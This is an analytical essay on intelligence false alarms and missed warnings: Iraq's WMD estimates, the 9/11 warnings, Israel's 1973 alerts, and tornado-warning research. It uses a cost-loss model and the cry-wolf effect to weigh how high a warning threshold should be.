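In 1990 analysts had seen no organised nuclear programme in Iraq and concluded that there wasn't one, but in 2002 they saw very little evidence of one and concluded that Iraq was hiding it. The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had concealed a large programme justified part of this change, because it showed that finding nothing was weaker evidence of absence than analysts had assumed. But by Bayes' theorem, finding nothing can only lower the probability of a programme or leave it about the same, because a country without a programme is at least as likely to show no trace of one as a country that has one.

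Analysts did not become alarmist immediately after the surprise of 1991. Through the 1990s they reported that Iraq wanted a bomb but had not restarted work on one. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but admitted that they couldn't tell whether that period had begun. Iraq shut out international inspectors in 1998, which gave it more opportunity to restart the work, yet in December 2000 the agencies saw no major steps toward doing so.

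The agencies' view began to change in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts took these to be parts for centrifuges. Al-Qaeda attacked six months later. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, later wrote that during 2002 analysts began to worry that they might "again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". The agencies had remembered the 1991 surprise for ten years without raising a false alarm, so it can't by itself explain their later error.

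### The warnings of 2001

US intelligence agencies warned about bin Laden repeatedly in 2001. The President's Daily Brief, a set of six to eight short articles that the CIA prepared for the president and a handful of senior officials, included more than 40 articles related to him between 20 January and 10 September, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. On 20 April, top officials received a briefing that bin Laden was planning "multiple operations". In early May, an informant told the FBI of a plan to attack London, Boston and New York, and on 15 May the CIA briefed the attorney general, John Ashcroft, on the threat.

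Bush had asked several times whether any of this pointed to an attack inside the United States. Two CIA analysts saw his question as a chance to say that the danger at home was current and serious. The result was the 6 August article "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", the 36th such item that year according to the excerpt in War on the Rocks. Much of the text, which Fox News' *Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US* reproduces, concerns the late 1990s. Bin Laden had hinted in television interviews that his followers would bring the fighting to America, and after American missile strikes in 1998 he had talked of retaliating in Washington. The article also mentioned suspicious activity that could be preparation for hijackings, but it gave no date, no target and no hint that hijackers would use aircraft as missiles.

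The 9/11 Commission describes the reports reaching officials in early 2001 as "frequent but fragmentary", with possible threats almost everywhere the United States had interests. Such reports are hard to act on even for someone who believes them, because most protective measures guard a particular place against a particular method. When a warning includes neither, each measure prevents only a small share of the expected loss, which raises its warning threshold.

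That excuses officials for not closing the right airport that morning, but it is a weaker excuse for the years before. The 9/11 Commission points out that even the modest American effort to contain Serbia in the late 1990s was orders of magnitude larger than the effort against al-Qaeda. The commissioners found no polling organisation that had asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. The analysts who followed bin Laden rated the danger as high, but the government gave it the budget and attention of a minor problem, and in that sense the attacks were a miss.

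The attacks killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers. Three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Jason Bram, James Orr and Carol Rapaport, estimated in 2002 that New York City had lost between $33 billion and $36 billion by the following June. About $22 billion of this was property damage and clean-up, nearly $8 billion was what the dead would have earned had they lived, and the rest was lost wages.

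### The missile threat that came first

Six months after the attacks, the arms-control specialist Joseph Cirincione argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failure* (2002) that an earlier false alarm about missile attack was partly to blame for the country's unreadiness. He argued that conservative politicians had spent the 1990s attacking the intelligence agencies for underrating the missile danger, until official assessments and budgets reflected their view. In 2001 the government's top security priority was a national missile defence, which cost $8 billion a year, while it set aside $1.7 billion to combat terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

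The most influential of the missile warnings came in 1998 from a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, who became secretary of defence in 2001. It concluded that North Korea and Iran could threaten the United States with long-range missiles within about five years of deciding to do so, and that the Americans might not notice the decision. In *Rumsfeld Reprise*, Thielmann (2003) compared this forecast with events five years later and found that none of the new missile powers had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one. Thielmann, who had worked in State Department intelligence, called the report a false alarm that had helped to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting missile defences.

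Most readers assumed that the forecast period had already begun when the report came out in 1998. Rumsfeld's defenders could answer that it began only when a country decided to build a missile, but that decision would be secret, which makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, nineteen years after the report.

The budget figures are the weaker part of Cirincione's case. The hijackers carried knives, not nuclear or biological weapons, so tripling the $1.7 billion wouldn't obviously have stopped them. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defence, had also defended the priority given to missile defence on the reasonable grounds that the country already had some ability to fight terrorists but none to stop missiles. The next dollar might therefore have done more good against missiles.

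Cirincione is more persuasive about officials' attention, which is scarcer than money. A few months before the attacks, five cabinet members went to Moscow solely to press for an end to the missile treaty. In February 2001 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress he feared a major terrorist attack on American interests within one or two years, but his warning was lost in a long list of other concerns. Cirincione says only that it is fair to ask whether a summer of meetings about al-Qaeda would have uncovered the plot, and nobody can show that it would have. Still, overestimating one threat can lead officials to underestimate another, and the resulting harm never appears in the budget for the first.

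The missile scare also changed how the agencies wrote. Under attack from Congress, they gave more prominence in their 1999 missile forecast to what "could" happen than to what was likely. Thielmann notes that readers had to search the forecast to learn that the total missile threat to the United States was about to fall by thousands of warheads as Russia's arsenal shrank. Three years later, analysts asked whether Iraq's aluminium tubes could be used in centrifuges, and every agency agreed that they could. The analysts gave much less weight to whether the tubes probably would be used that way.

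### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, several senators asked for a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's later inquiry, the intelligence agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to the subject. They finished this one within weeks. The table compares the main judgments of the estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), with the WMD Commission's account of what the Iraq Survey Group found when it searched the country after the invasion.

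| Subject | What the agencies judged in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009 | No attempt to rebuild after 1991, and a steadily shrinking ability to do so |
| Aluminium tubes | "Compelling evidence" of a uranium enrichment effort, in most agencies' view | Best explained as parts for 81-millimetre rockets |
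| Biological weapons | An active programme, mostly larger than before the Gulf War, with mobile factories | No stockpiles and no mobile factories |
| Chemical weapons | Renewed production, and probably 100 to 500 tonnes in stock | No substantial stockpile and no credible sign of new production |
| Missiles | Ranges beyond the United Nations limit of 150 km | Correct |

The error had mostly ordinary causes. Analysts began with a reasonable hypothesis, that a government which had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors was probably still hiding something, but they came to treat it as a presumption that Iraq had to disprove. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, although the tubes had the same dimensions as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared in 1996. Almost everything analysts believed about mobile biological weapons factories came from one informant,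 codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. They also used reports from a second source whom the US government already knew to be a fabricator.

Some officials did better. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear programme. It noticed that Iraq was buying the tubes in huge quantities and with little of the usual secrecy, which would be odd for a country building a bomb. Energy Department experts, who knew most about centrifuges, also thought the tubes were for rockets, but they accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Even INR, whose estimate was the lowest, believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep up its nuclear abilities. That estimate was still too high, as the lowest forecast of Soviet missiles, by the Army and Navy, had been in 1960.

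Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, count 42 paragraphs supporting the main judgment at the front of the estimate and two setting out the dissent. They trace this kind of imbalance to the belief that an analyst's job is to find the single right answer. Suppose an analyst thinks one outcome is 60% likely and the other 40%. Either of two scoring rules would reward her for sounding certain rather than admitting doubt. If her superiors score her by how often her predictions come true, she can expect 0.6 points for naming only the likelier outcome. If they award her the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, an honest 60–40 split earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, while claiming certainty in the likelier outcome earns an average of 0.6.

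The published version of the intelligence estimate left out even the doubts that the agencies had expressed in the secret version. The secret version opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the published version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), opened with "Iraq has continued". The published opening judgments also omitted the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* later marked the missing words.

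### What the war cost

Estimates of how many Iraqis died differ by more than a factor of ten for the same period, mainly because researchers used different methods. By mid-2006 Iraq Body Count, a British project that adds up civilian deaths from press, hospital and morgue reports, had recorded about 48,000 violent deaths. Its count misses deaths that went unreported. The Iraq Family Health Survey, which the Iraqi government ran with the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000 violent deaths, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000, based on interviews with more than 9,000 households about deaths in the family.

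A smaller survey in *The Lancet* by Gilbert Burnham and colleagues (2006) estimated 655,000 deaths above the number expected at pre-war death rates, with a range of 393,000 to 943,000. The total includes deaths from disease and the collapse of services, but about 600,000 were violent, so including non-violent deaths explains little of the gap. The team extrapolated from some 300 violent deaths among about 1,850 households, so each represented about 2,000 deaths nationwide. A modest bias in choosing households would therefore have had a large effect on the estimate. The main American association of survey researchers later censured Burnham for refusing to disclose parts of his method.

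A third survey, by Amy Hagopian and colleagues (2013), covered the years to mid-2011 and estimated about 405,000 excess deaths, or 461,000 when adjusted for families who had fled. The first figure had a wide uncertainty range, from 48,000 to 751,000. It is safest to conclude that violence killed well over 100,000 Iraqis in those years and that the true toll may be several times higher. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers also died.

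By 2008 the United Nations refugee agency counted about 4.7 million Iraqis who had left their homes, around two million of them abroad. More than a million of those inside Iraq had moved before the invasion, so the war did not displace all 4.7 million.

The money came in far above the forecasts. In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's economic adviser, suggested that a war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion. The budget director, Mitch Daniels, later offered $50 billion to $60 billion. In 2023 Brown University's Costs of War project put American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion so far, and at $2.9 trillion once it added the care that the country will owe its veterans up to 2050. (This includes the later campaign against Islamic State, a group that grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in occupied Iraq.)

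In late 2002 the economist William Nordhaus gave a wider range of cost estimates than the official forecasts, from $99 billion for a short war to $1.9 trillion for a long one that also disrupted the oil market and the economy. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, observes that hardly anyone challenged the administration's promise of a short, cheap occupation. Americans argued for months about how likely the threat was but barely discussed the cost of acting on it, although the official forecasts of that cost were off by a factor of at least 14.

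Lost credibility is harder to measure. Knight Ridder's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* reported that the WMD Commission called the episode one of the "most damaging" intelligence failures in recent American history. By 2004, Kaufmann could cite surveys showing that opinion of the United States had worsened around the world and that support for views like al-Qaeda's had grown. People were reacting to the war as well as to the mistake about weapons, and the surveys don't separate the two.

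### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind, in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), describes a meeting in November 2001 about Pakistani scientists who had been in contact with al-Qaeda. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty in its response. Suskind believes this principle later guided policy on Iraq.

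Under the cost-loss rule, acting on a 1% chance makes sense if the loss is at least 100 times the cost of acting. The loss from a nuclear explosion in Manhattan would be many thousands of times the cost of sending a few intelligence officers to Pakistan, so 1% would be far too high a threshold for sending them. The doctrine goes wrong when people apply it to a different action without a new calculation. Read literally, it is also much more extreme than a 1% threshold, because someone who treats a 1% chance as a certainty will spend up to the full value of the loss to prevent it, while the cost-loss rule justifies spending at most a hundredth of that.

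The Daniels forecast put the cost of a war in Iraq at $60 billion. At the doctrine's 1% threshold, that cost implies that the war would prevent a loss of $6 trillion, which is large but not absurd for a nuclear attack on an American city and its aftermath. The table keeps that loss fixed, ignores inflation, and shows how likely the attack would have to be for war to be worthwhile.

| Cost of the war | Threshold if war removes the whole danger | Threshold if war removes half of it |
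|---|---|---|
| $60 billion (Daniels) | 1% | 2% |
| $200 billion (Lindsey's upper figure) | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| $2.9 trillion (Costs of War project, 2023) | 48% | 97% |

At the actual cost, the war would have had to remove at least 48% of the danger to be worthwhile, even if an attack had been certain. Keeping the threshold at 1% would require valuing the loss at $290 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. Starting from Lindsey's $200 billion favors the doctrine more, since the implied loss rises to $20 trillion, but the threshold at the actual cost is still about 15%.

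Nobody in 2002 knew what the war would cost, so judging the decision by the actual cost would be hindsight. But officials could have used a weighted average of the possible costs instead of a hopeful guess. Giving Nordhaus's short war an 80% chance and his long war a 20% chance yields an expected cost of about $460 billion, which puts the threshold near 8%.

Measured in lives, the probability of attack needed to justify the war depends on whose deaths are counted. In March 2003 Bush warned that terrorists with Iraqi weapons could one day kill "hundreds of thousands" of people. If an attack would kill 300,000 and only American soldiers' deaths count as a cost, the 4,500 who died give a threshold of 1.5%, close to Cheney's 1%. Adding the Family Health Survey's estimate of 151,000 violent Iraqi deaths raises the threshold to 52%. Using Hagopian's estimate of 461,000 instead raises it above 100%,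 so even the certainty of an attack would not justify the war.

Even before the invasion of Iraq, it was doubtful that war could remove the danger. The agencies thought that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, was for the time being "drawing a line short of conducting terrorist attacks" against the United States. In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* they judged that Iraq would probably attempt such attacks if it feared an imminent assault on the regime's survival, and that Saddam might turn to al-Qaeda if he grew desperate enough. They had low confidence in these judgments. But if they were right, an invasion would create the situation in which an attack was most likely, and so could increase the danger in the short run.

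Defenders of the war can reply that it also removed a brutal dictator, and that anyone who values this should count it as a benefit. That is fair, but it makes the case for war depend on something other than the threat. They can add that doing nothing had its own dangers, but the government could also have let the inspectors continue. Inspections resumed in late 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency soon concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Further months of inspection would have cost very little compared with a war, even with an army waiting in the Gulf to keep Iraq cooperative, and they would have improved discrimination between real and false threats rather than only moving the threshold for action.

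Friedman and Zeckhauser call it "probability neglect" when people consider how bad an outcome would be but not how likely it is. Secretary of State Colin Powell came close to this in February 2003 when he told the United Nations that the United States "will not and cannot" run the risk of leaving Saddam Hussein with weapons of mass destruction.

### Did the estimate cause the war?

Kaufmann argues that Bush and his senior officials were set on removing Saddam from early 2001, and that the public campaign for war was under way months before the agencies wrote their estimate. He gives a four-part test for telling threat inflation from ordinary caution: claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case claims on one unrelated issue after another, a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence, and circular reasoning. He finds all four in the administration's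 case. As an example of circular reasoning, officials cited Saddam's hostile intentions as proof that he had the weapons, and cited the weapons as proof of his intentions.

Other sources offer some support. A Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation describes estimates of danger as "more servants of policy preferences than their cause", and suggests that scholars are too quick to blame honest misperception because it is a problem they can offer to fix. John Prados and Christopher Ames studied declassified British and American papers and found no serious consideration of any course except war, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Wolfowitz said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was the one reason for war everyone could agree on.

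Kaufmann goes too far when he says that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies. The WMD Commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments, as the Arms Control Association reported, and it documented how they reached those judgments. It found no evidence of political pressure, and the analysts themselves denied that pressure had changed their conclusions. But according to Time's *No Holds Barred*, the commission did not address whether senior officials had exaggerated what the agencies gave them. Analysts could have made honest mistakes that officials then selected and exaggerated.

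The timing of the errors doesn't settle whether political pressure caused them. A later Carnegie Endowment review found the published American assessments fairly reasonable until the October 2002 estimate, which suggests that the push for war influenced the intelligence. But the CIA had already misjudged the tubes by 2001, when few people were calling for an invasion. Most likely, the analysts made that mistake on their own, and in 2002 nobody in power had any reason to look for it.

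Other scholars have responded to Kaufmann in different ways. Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz, in *Fixing the Meaning of 9/11* (2007), put less weight on beliefs about the weapons. They argue that after the attacks Bush's talk of a "war on terror" became the only acceptable way to discuss security, which left leading Democrats without a language in which to oppose him. Frank Harvey, in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011), doubts that the administration's zeal was decisive. Politicians of both parties had believed for years that Iraq was hiding weapons, and he thinks a President Al Gore would probably have ended up at war too. If he is right, the false alarm had much more influence than Kaufmann allows, but that alarm was older and broader than the October estimate.

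Well-calibrated analysts might have judged that Iraq more likely than not had hidden chemical or biological weapons, that it was unlikely to have revived its nuclear programme, and that the evidence for both was thin. They would not have concluded that Iraq had disarmed. The WMD Commission accepts that it was reasonable to start from the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons, and notes that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew some of the facts that would have refuted it.

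That would have made no difference to anyone who wanted to act on a 1% risk. The danger that officials described also required Saddam to have the weapons and give them to terrorists, and the terrorists to use them successfully. If the chances of these three steps were 90%, 5% and 50%, the overall risk would be about 2%. Cutting the first figure to 60% would only lower the risk to 1.5%. An honest estimate of how likely Saddam was to hand over his weapons would have mattered more, and the agencies already thought he might do this only in desperation.

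Members of Congress presumably wanted better odds than 1% before they voted for war, so a more candid estimate had a better chance of influencing them. The Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23. Twenty-eight senators would have had to change sides to defeat it, because Cheney would have broken a tie. According to the *Washington Post*, no more than six senators had read beyond the summary of the secret estimate, so better analysis in the body would have reached almost none of them. Putting the doubts in the published version might have changed more votes and might have reduced support for the administration abroad. It probably wouldn't have stopped a president who had made up his mind, but it could have given the inspectors more time.

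### Which error pays for the war?

The missed attacks of 2001 killed about 3,000 people and directly cost some tens of billions of dollars. The reaction cost far more. In *The U.S. budgetary costs of the post-9/11 wars*, Crawford (2021) estimates that the United States had spent or requested about $5.8 trillion "in reaction to the 9/11 attacks". This covers the war zones, counterterrorism at home and interest on the borrowing. Future care for veterans adds more than $2.2 trillion, for a total of about $8 trillion.

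Crawford counts only the reaction, and she includes Iraq, even though it had no part in the attacks. In 2011 the *New York Times* counted both the damage and the reaction and got a total of $3.3 trillion, of which deaths and physical destruction made up $55 billion, or less than 2%.

These totals show what followed from the attacks, but they are misleading as a measure of the cost of failing to prevent them, because a government chooses its reaction. Suppose a $1 billion security measure would have prevented the attacks. Against a direct loss of $55 billion, it would have been worth taking if the probability of the attacks was above 1.8%. Against $8 trillion, the threshold falls to about one in 8,000, and almost any precaution against almost any plot would pass. An adviser who used the larger figure would be telling the government to spend heavily on prevention because it couldn't trust itself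 to respond sensibly. Given what happened, some allowance for a poor response is realistic, but planning a better one is cheaper than guarding everything.

Before the attacks of September 2001, most experts and several future members of the administration thought that the United States could contain Saddam without removing him. The invasion probably would not have happened without the shock of the attacks, and it might not have happened without the false alarm about weapons either. If both were necessary, avoiding either error would have prevented the war, so its full $2.9 trillion cost can be attributed to each. Adding the cost of the misses to the cost of the false alarms would then count the war twice.

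## Whether false alarms weaken the response to real ones

A false alarm wastes whatever people spend on responding to it, and it may also make them slower to respond next time, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The cost-loss rule leaves this effect out because it assumes that people act on every warning. If false alarms make later warnings less effective, the warning threshold should be higher than C/L, by an amount that depends on the strength of the effect. The best-known example is Israel, which prepared in the spring of 1973 for an attack that did not come, then was caught unready when one came in October. One country's experience isn't enough to measure the effect, and the best measurements come from tornado warnings.

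### Israel's alert in the spring of 1973

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula and Syria's Golan Heights since 1967. It held them with a small regular army and relied on reservists, who needed a day or more to reach the front, so it needed advance warning of an attack.

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had called 1971 the "year of decision" and let it pass without a war. In November 1972, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, reported that he had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Eli Zeira, the new head of Military Intelligence, thought the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal was "close to zero", according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. Prime Minister Golda Meir was less sure and told her ministers, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." A few weeks later, news came that Sadat had backed away from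 the plan.

The warnings returned in the spring. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* describes minutes from 24 April 1973, in which Zeira told Meir of reports that Egypt and Syria might attack within a month, though he didn't believe them. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took the reports more seriously and began preparing the army for war, in an alert known as Blue-White. The Egyptian army then stood down. Historians disagree about how many reservists Israel called up, and estimates of the alert's cost range from about $10 million to about $35 million.

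QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a repost of a Times of Israel article, describes how the alert raised Zeira's standing. Insiders praised him as the one general who had stayed calm, and from then on neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his judgement. Israelis learned only after the war that the alert had been premature rather than false, and that Zeira had been right for the wrong reason. Sadat had meant to attack in May but agreed to wait because his ally, President Hafez Assad of Syria, needed time to absorb new Soviet weapons.

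### October

In September 1973, Israel received 11 warnings of war from foreign intelligence sources. On the 25th, King Hussein of Jordan secretly flew in to see Prime Minister Golda Meir. According to some accounts, he explicitly warned her of a joint attack, but Brookings' *Enigma* notes that what he told her is still disputed. Egypt announced a military exercise along the Suez Canal for 1 to 7 October, and long convoys began to arrive there at night.

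Arye Shalev, who ran Military Intelligence's research department, briefed Meir in the first days of October. He explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise, reminded her that his department had been right in May, and rated the risk of war as low. His appeal to May is the most direct evidence that the spring alert weakened the response in October. It was also a poor argument, because the forces facing Israel were several times larger than they had been in May. According to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis, Syria had 850 tanks near the front on the Golan Heights, up from 250 in May, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from two.

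On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines anyway, but the army alerted no reservists (Center for Israel Education, 2014). At 3:50 the next morning, on Yom Kippur, Meir's military secretary woke her with a message from the head of the Mossad. A highly placed Egyptian source had told him that the attack would come that day, and put the chance at 99%. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Elazar then argued for calling up most of the fighting forces, and Dayan for calling up fewer. Meir sided with Elazar, but she refused to strike first for fear of losing American support. The attack began at about 2 p.m.

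Syrian tanks broke through the thin Israeli line on the Golan Heights, and the Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal. *The Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War of 1973* (Spinder, 2016) dates full Israeli mobilisation to 9 October. Israel recovered and ended the war with some troops west of the canal and others not far from Damascus, but it had more than 2,000 dead and more than 7,000 wounded.

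### A false alarm or a fixed belief

A commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, published its first findings on 1 April 1974. According to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, the commission blamed Zeira and Shalev for slavishly following what Israelis called "the concept". The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* describes this as the belief that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could match Israel's, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The commission recommended removing both men and Elazar. It found no fault with Dayan, and it praised Meir for ordering the mobilisation on the morning of the attack. Elazar resigned, protesting that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different standards.

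On this account, the spring alert had little effect on how Zeira judged the warnings in October. He had already put the chance of a canal crossing close to zero in December 1972, five months before the alert. The concept explains why he dismissed the warnings in both May and October.

The American record supports the same conclusion. The United States had not paid for Blue-White, yet its agencies also judged that there would be no attack. Their own review that December, quoted in Penney's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, called those conclusions "starkly" wrong. According to an essay published by the CIA (2012), the agencies too had "credible information" from May 1973 that Sadat was not bluffing. But American analysts had watched the same false starts as the Israelis. Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur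 War* records that some of them took the build-up for another exercise like those of the previous two years.

Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, accepts much of the commission's case but thinks it relied on hindsight. The commissioners focused on the signs that turned out to matter and gave too little weight to those that pointed the other way. Egypt and Syria created some of those misleading signs deliberately. They planted newspaper stories about neglected equipment, and Syria dug its tanks in as if to meet an Israeli attack. Shlaim also blames the structure of Israeli intelligence, in which only one department assessed what all the others collected, so nobody could present a rival view.

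The concept can't explain why Dayan and Elazar behaved differently in the two crises. In the spring they prepared for war despite Zeira's low estimate of the chance of war, but in October they heard much the same estimate and left the reservists at home. The obvious change was that Zeira had been right in May.

The peaceful spring should have lowered commanders' estimates of the chance of war only modestly, as a simple example shows. Suppose that in April a commander gave equal weight to Zeira's view, that the chance of war was perhaps 5%, and to a more worried view, that it was 50%. (*Golda's meltdown*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the American analyst Roger Merrick put the chance of war within six months at better than 50-50 that May.) The commander's own estimate would be 27.5%. A peaceful spring is about twice as likely if Zeira's view is right, so the commander should raise the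 weight on that view from a half to about two-thirds. If the chance of war under each view were the same for the autumn as for the spring, the commander's estimate would fall only to about 21%.

That is still high enough to justify a call-up on most assumptions. We can assume that an alert cost $35 million and that the war cost Israel about $7 billion, leaving aside the dead. If earlier mobilisation would have prevented a tenth of that loss, an alert was justified when the chance of war was above 5%. A full call-up would have cost more because it would have taken much of the workforce from its jobs, but even at $100 million the threshold would be only 14%. It was reasonable to trust Zeira more after May, but not to stop preparing for the chance that he was wrong.

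Calling up the reserves cost money, and Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, mentions a fear that total mobilisation would itself cause escalation. It was also uncertain how much an earlier call-up would have achieved. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) describes a study by the army's historians, which found that the air force had planned for the war as if Egypt's new missile batteries along the canal made little difference. More warning would not have fixed that planning error.

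The commanders were also too confident in the troops they already had. Shmuel Even's INSS article *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* argues that Elazar and Dayan failed to see how badly the regular army might struggle before the reserves arrived. A commander who thinks the regulars can hold for two days sees little to gain from calling up reserves early, however likely the attack. So the false alarm in the spring was probably one cause of the missed mobilisation but not the main one. The concept led to the low estimate of the chance of attack, and the false alarm made the commanders less willing to prepare in case that estimate was wrong.

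Israel missed another attack on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Two weeks earlier, around the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit had written to his staff that the error of 1973 could recur, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack and thought it unrealistic. As in 1973, false alarms seem to have played a smaller part than a fixed belief about the enemy. On the night before the attack, Hamas fighters switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards, and the army and the security service Shin Bet later said that the same cards had been switched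 on before without an attack.

### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service issues enough tornado warnings for researchers to compare places with many false alarms to places with few. About three-quarters of the warnings are false, yet people still take shelter, so false alarms have not led them to ignore warnings altogether, as the villagers do in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf.

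In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. When that share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The share of false warnings fell nationally over the period, and they estimate that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

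They then compared this harm with the benefit of warning more readily and found that the two were about the same size. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives just by raising or lowering its warning threshold. Distinguishing dangerous storms from harmless ones more accurately would still help.

Simmons and Sutter could count deaths, but they couldn't tell who had heard a warning and ignored it. As in any comparison between places, areas with many false warnings may differ in other ways that put people at risk, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences.

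Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to spend money on salting a town's roads, and they paid a large penalty if the roads froze untreated. They saw a forecast of the overnight low and a recommendation from a computerised adviser, whose rate of false alarms differed between groups. People followed the advice less and made worse decisions when the rate was very high. But a slightly lower rate made no significant difference, and a very low rate also led to worse decisions, presumably because an adviser that rarely gives a false alarm misses more frosts.

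Telling people the probability of freezing helped more. Participants who saw it followed the advice more often and made better decisions, probably because a stated 30% chance prepares people for a mild night, so they don't see one as the forecaster's mistake. The stakes were small sums in a laboratory, far lower than in a tornado, but the experiment does isolate false alarms as a cause.

Later surveys are less clear. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed people who had recently been under a tornado warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match their counties' records and did not predict whether they acted. False alarms seem unlikely to deter people who don't notice them, so something else about those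 counties may explain part of the result.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Neither the actual share of false warnings in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they would take protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would.

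Survey answers about sheltering are weaker evidence than death counts, so Lim and colleagues' results don't cancel out Simmons and Sutter's. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do weaken the response in some settings, but that the effect is moderate and easy to exaggerate. Even the highest estimate, 29% more deaths, is far from the collapse in response that the fable describes.

### How far to raise the threshold

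Roulston and Smith worked out what a forecaster should do if false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. In their model, compliance, the share of people who act on a warning, depends on the threshold, the probability above which the forecaster warns. In the simplest version the two are equal, so 10% of people respond if she warns whenever the probability is above 10%, and 90% respond if she waits until it is above 90%.

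A low threshold now gives warnings that nobody heeds, while a high one gives warnings that everybody heeds but that come before few of the disasters. Suppose that protective action costs almost nothing and that the forecaster is equally likely to arrive at any probability between 0 and 1. If t is the threshold, the share of disasters that follow a warning is 1 − t². Multiplying this by the share of people who respond, t, gives the share of the loss that warnings prevent:

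t(1 − t²) = t − t³.

This is largest where its slope, 1 − 3t², is zero. That gives t = 1/√3, or about 58%.

| Warning threshold | People who respond | Disasters preceded by a warning | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 91% | 27% |
| 58% | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 17% |

If people always responded to warnings, the best threshold would be close to zero, because acting costs so little. The cry-wolf effect raises it to 58%. The threshold is almost the same when acting has a modest cost. In the shepherd boy's village, where C/L is 0.1, the effect raises it from 10% to about 59%. Roulston and Smith note that the British severe weather service was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which looks far too high under the ordinary rule but about right once the cry-wolf effect is included.

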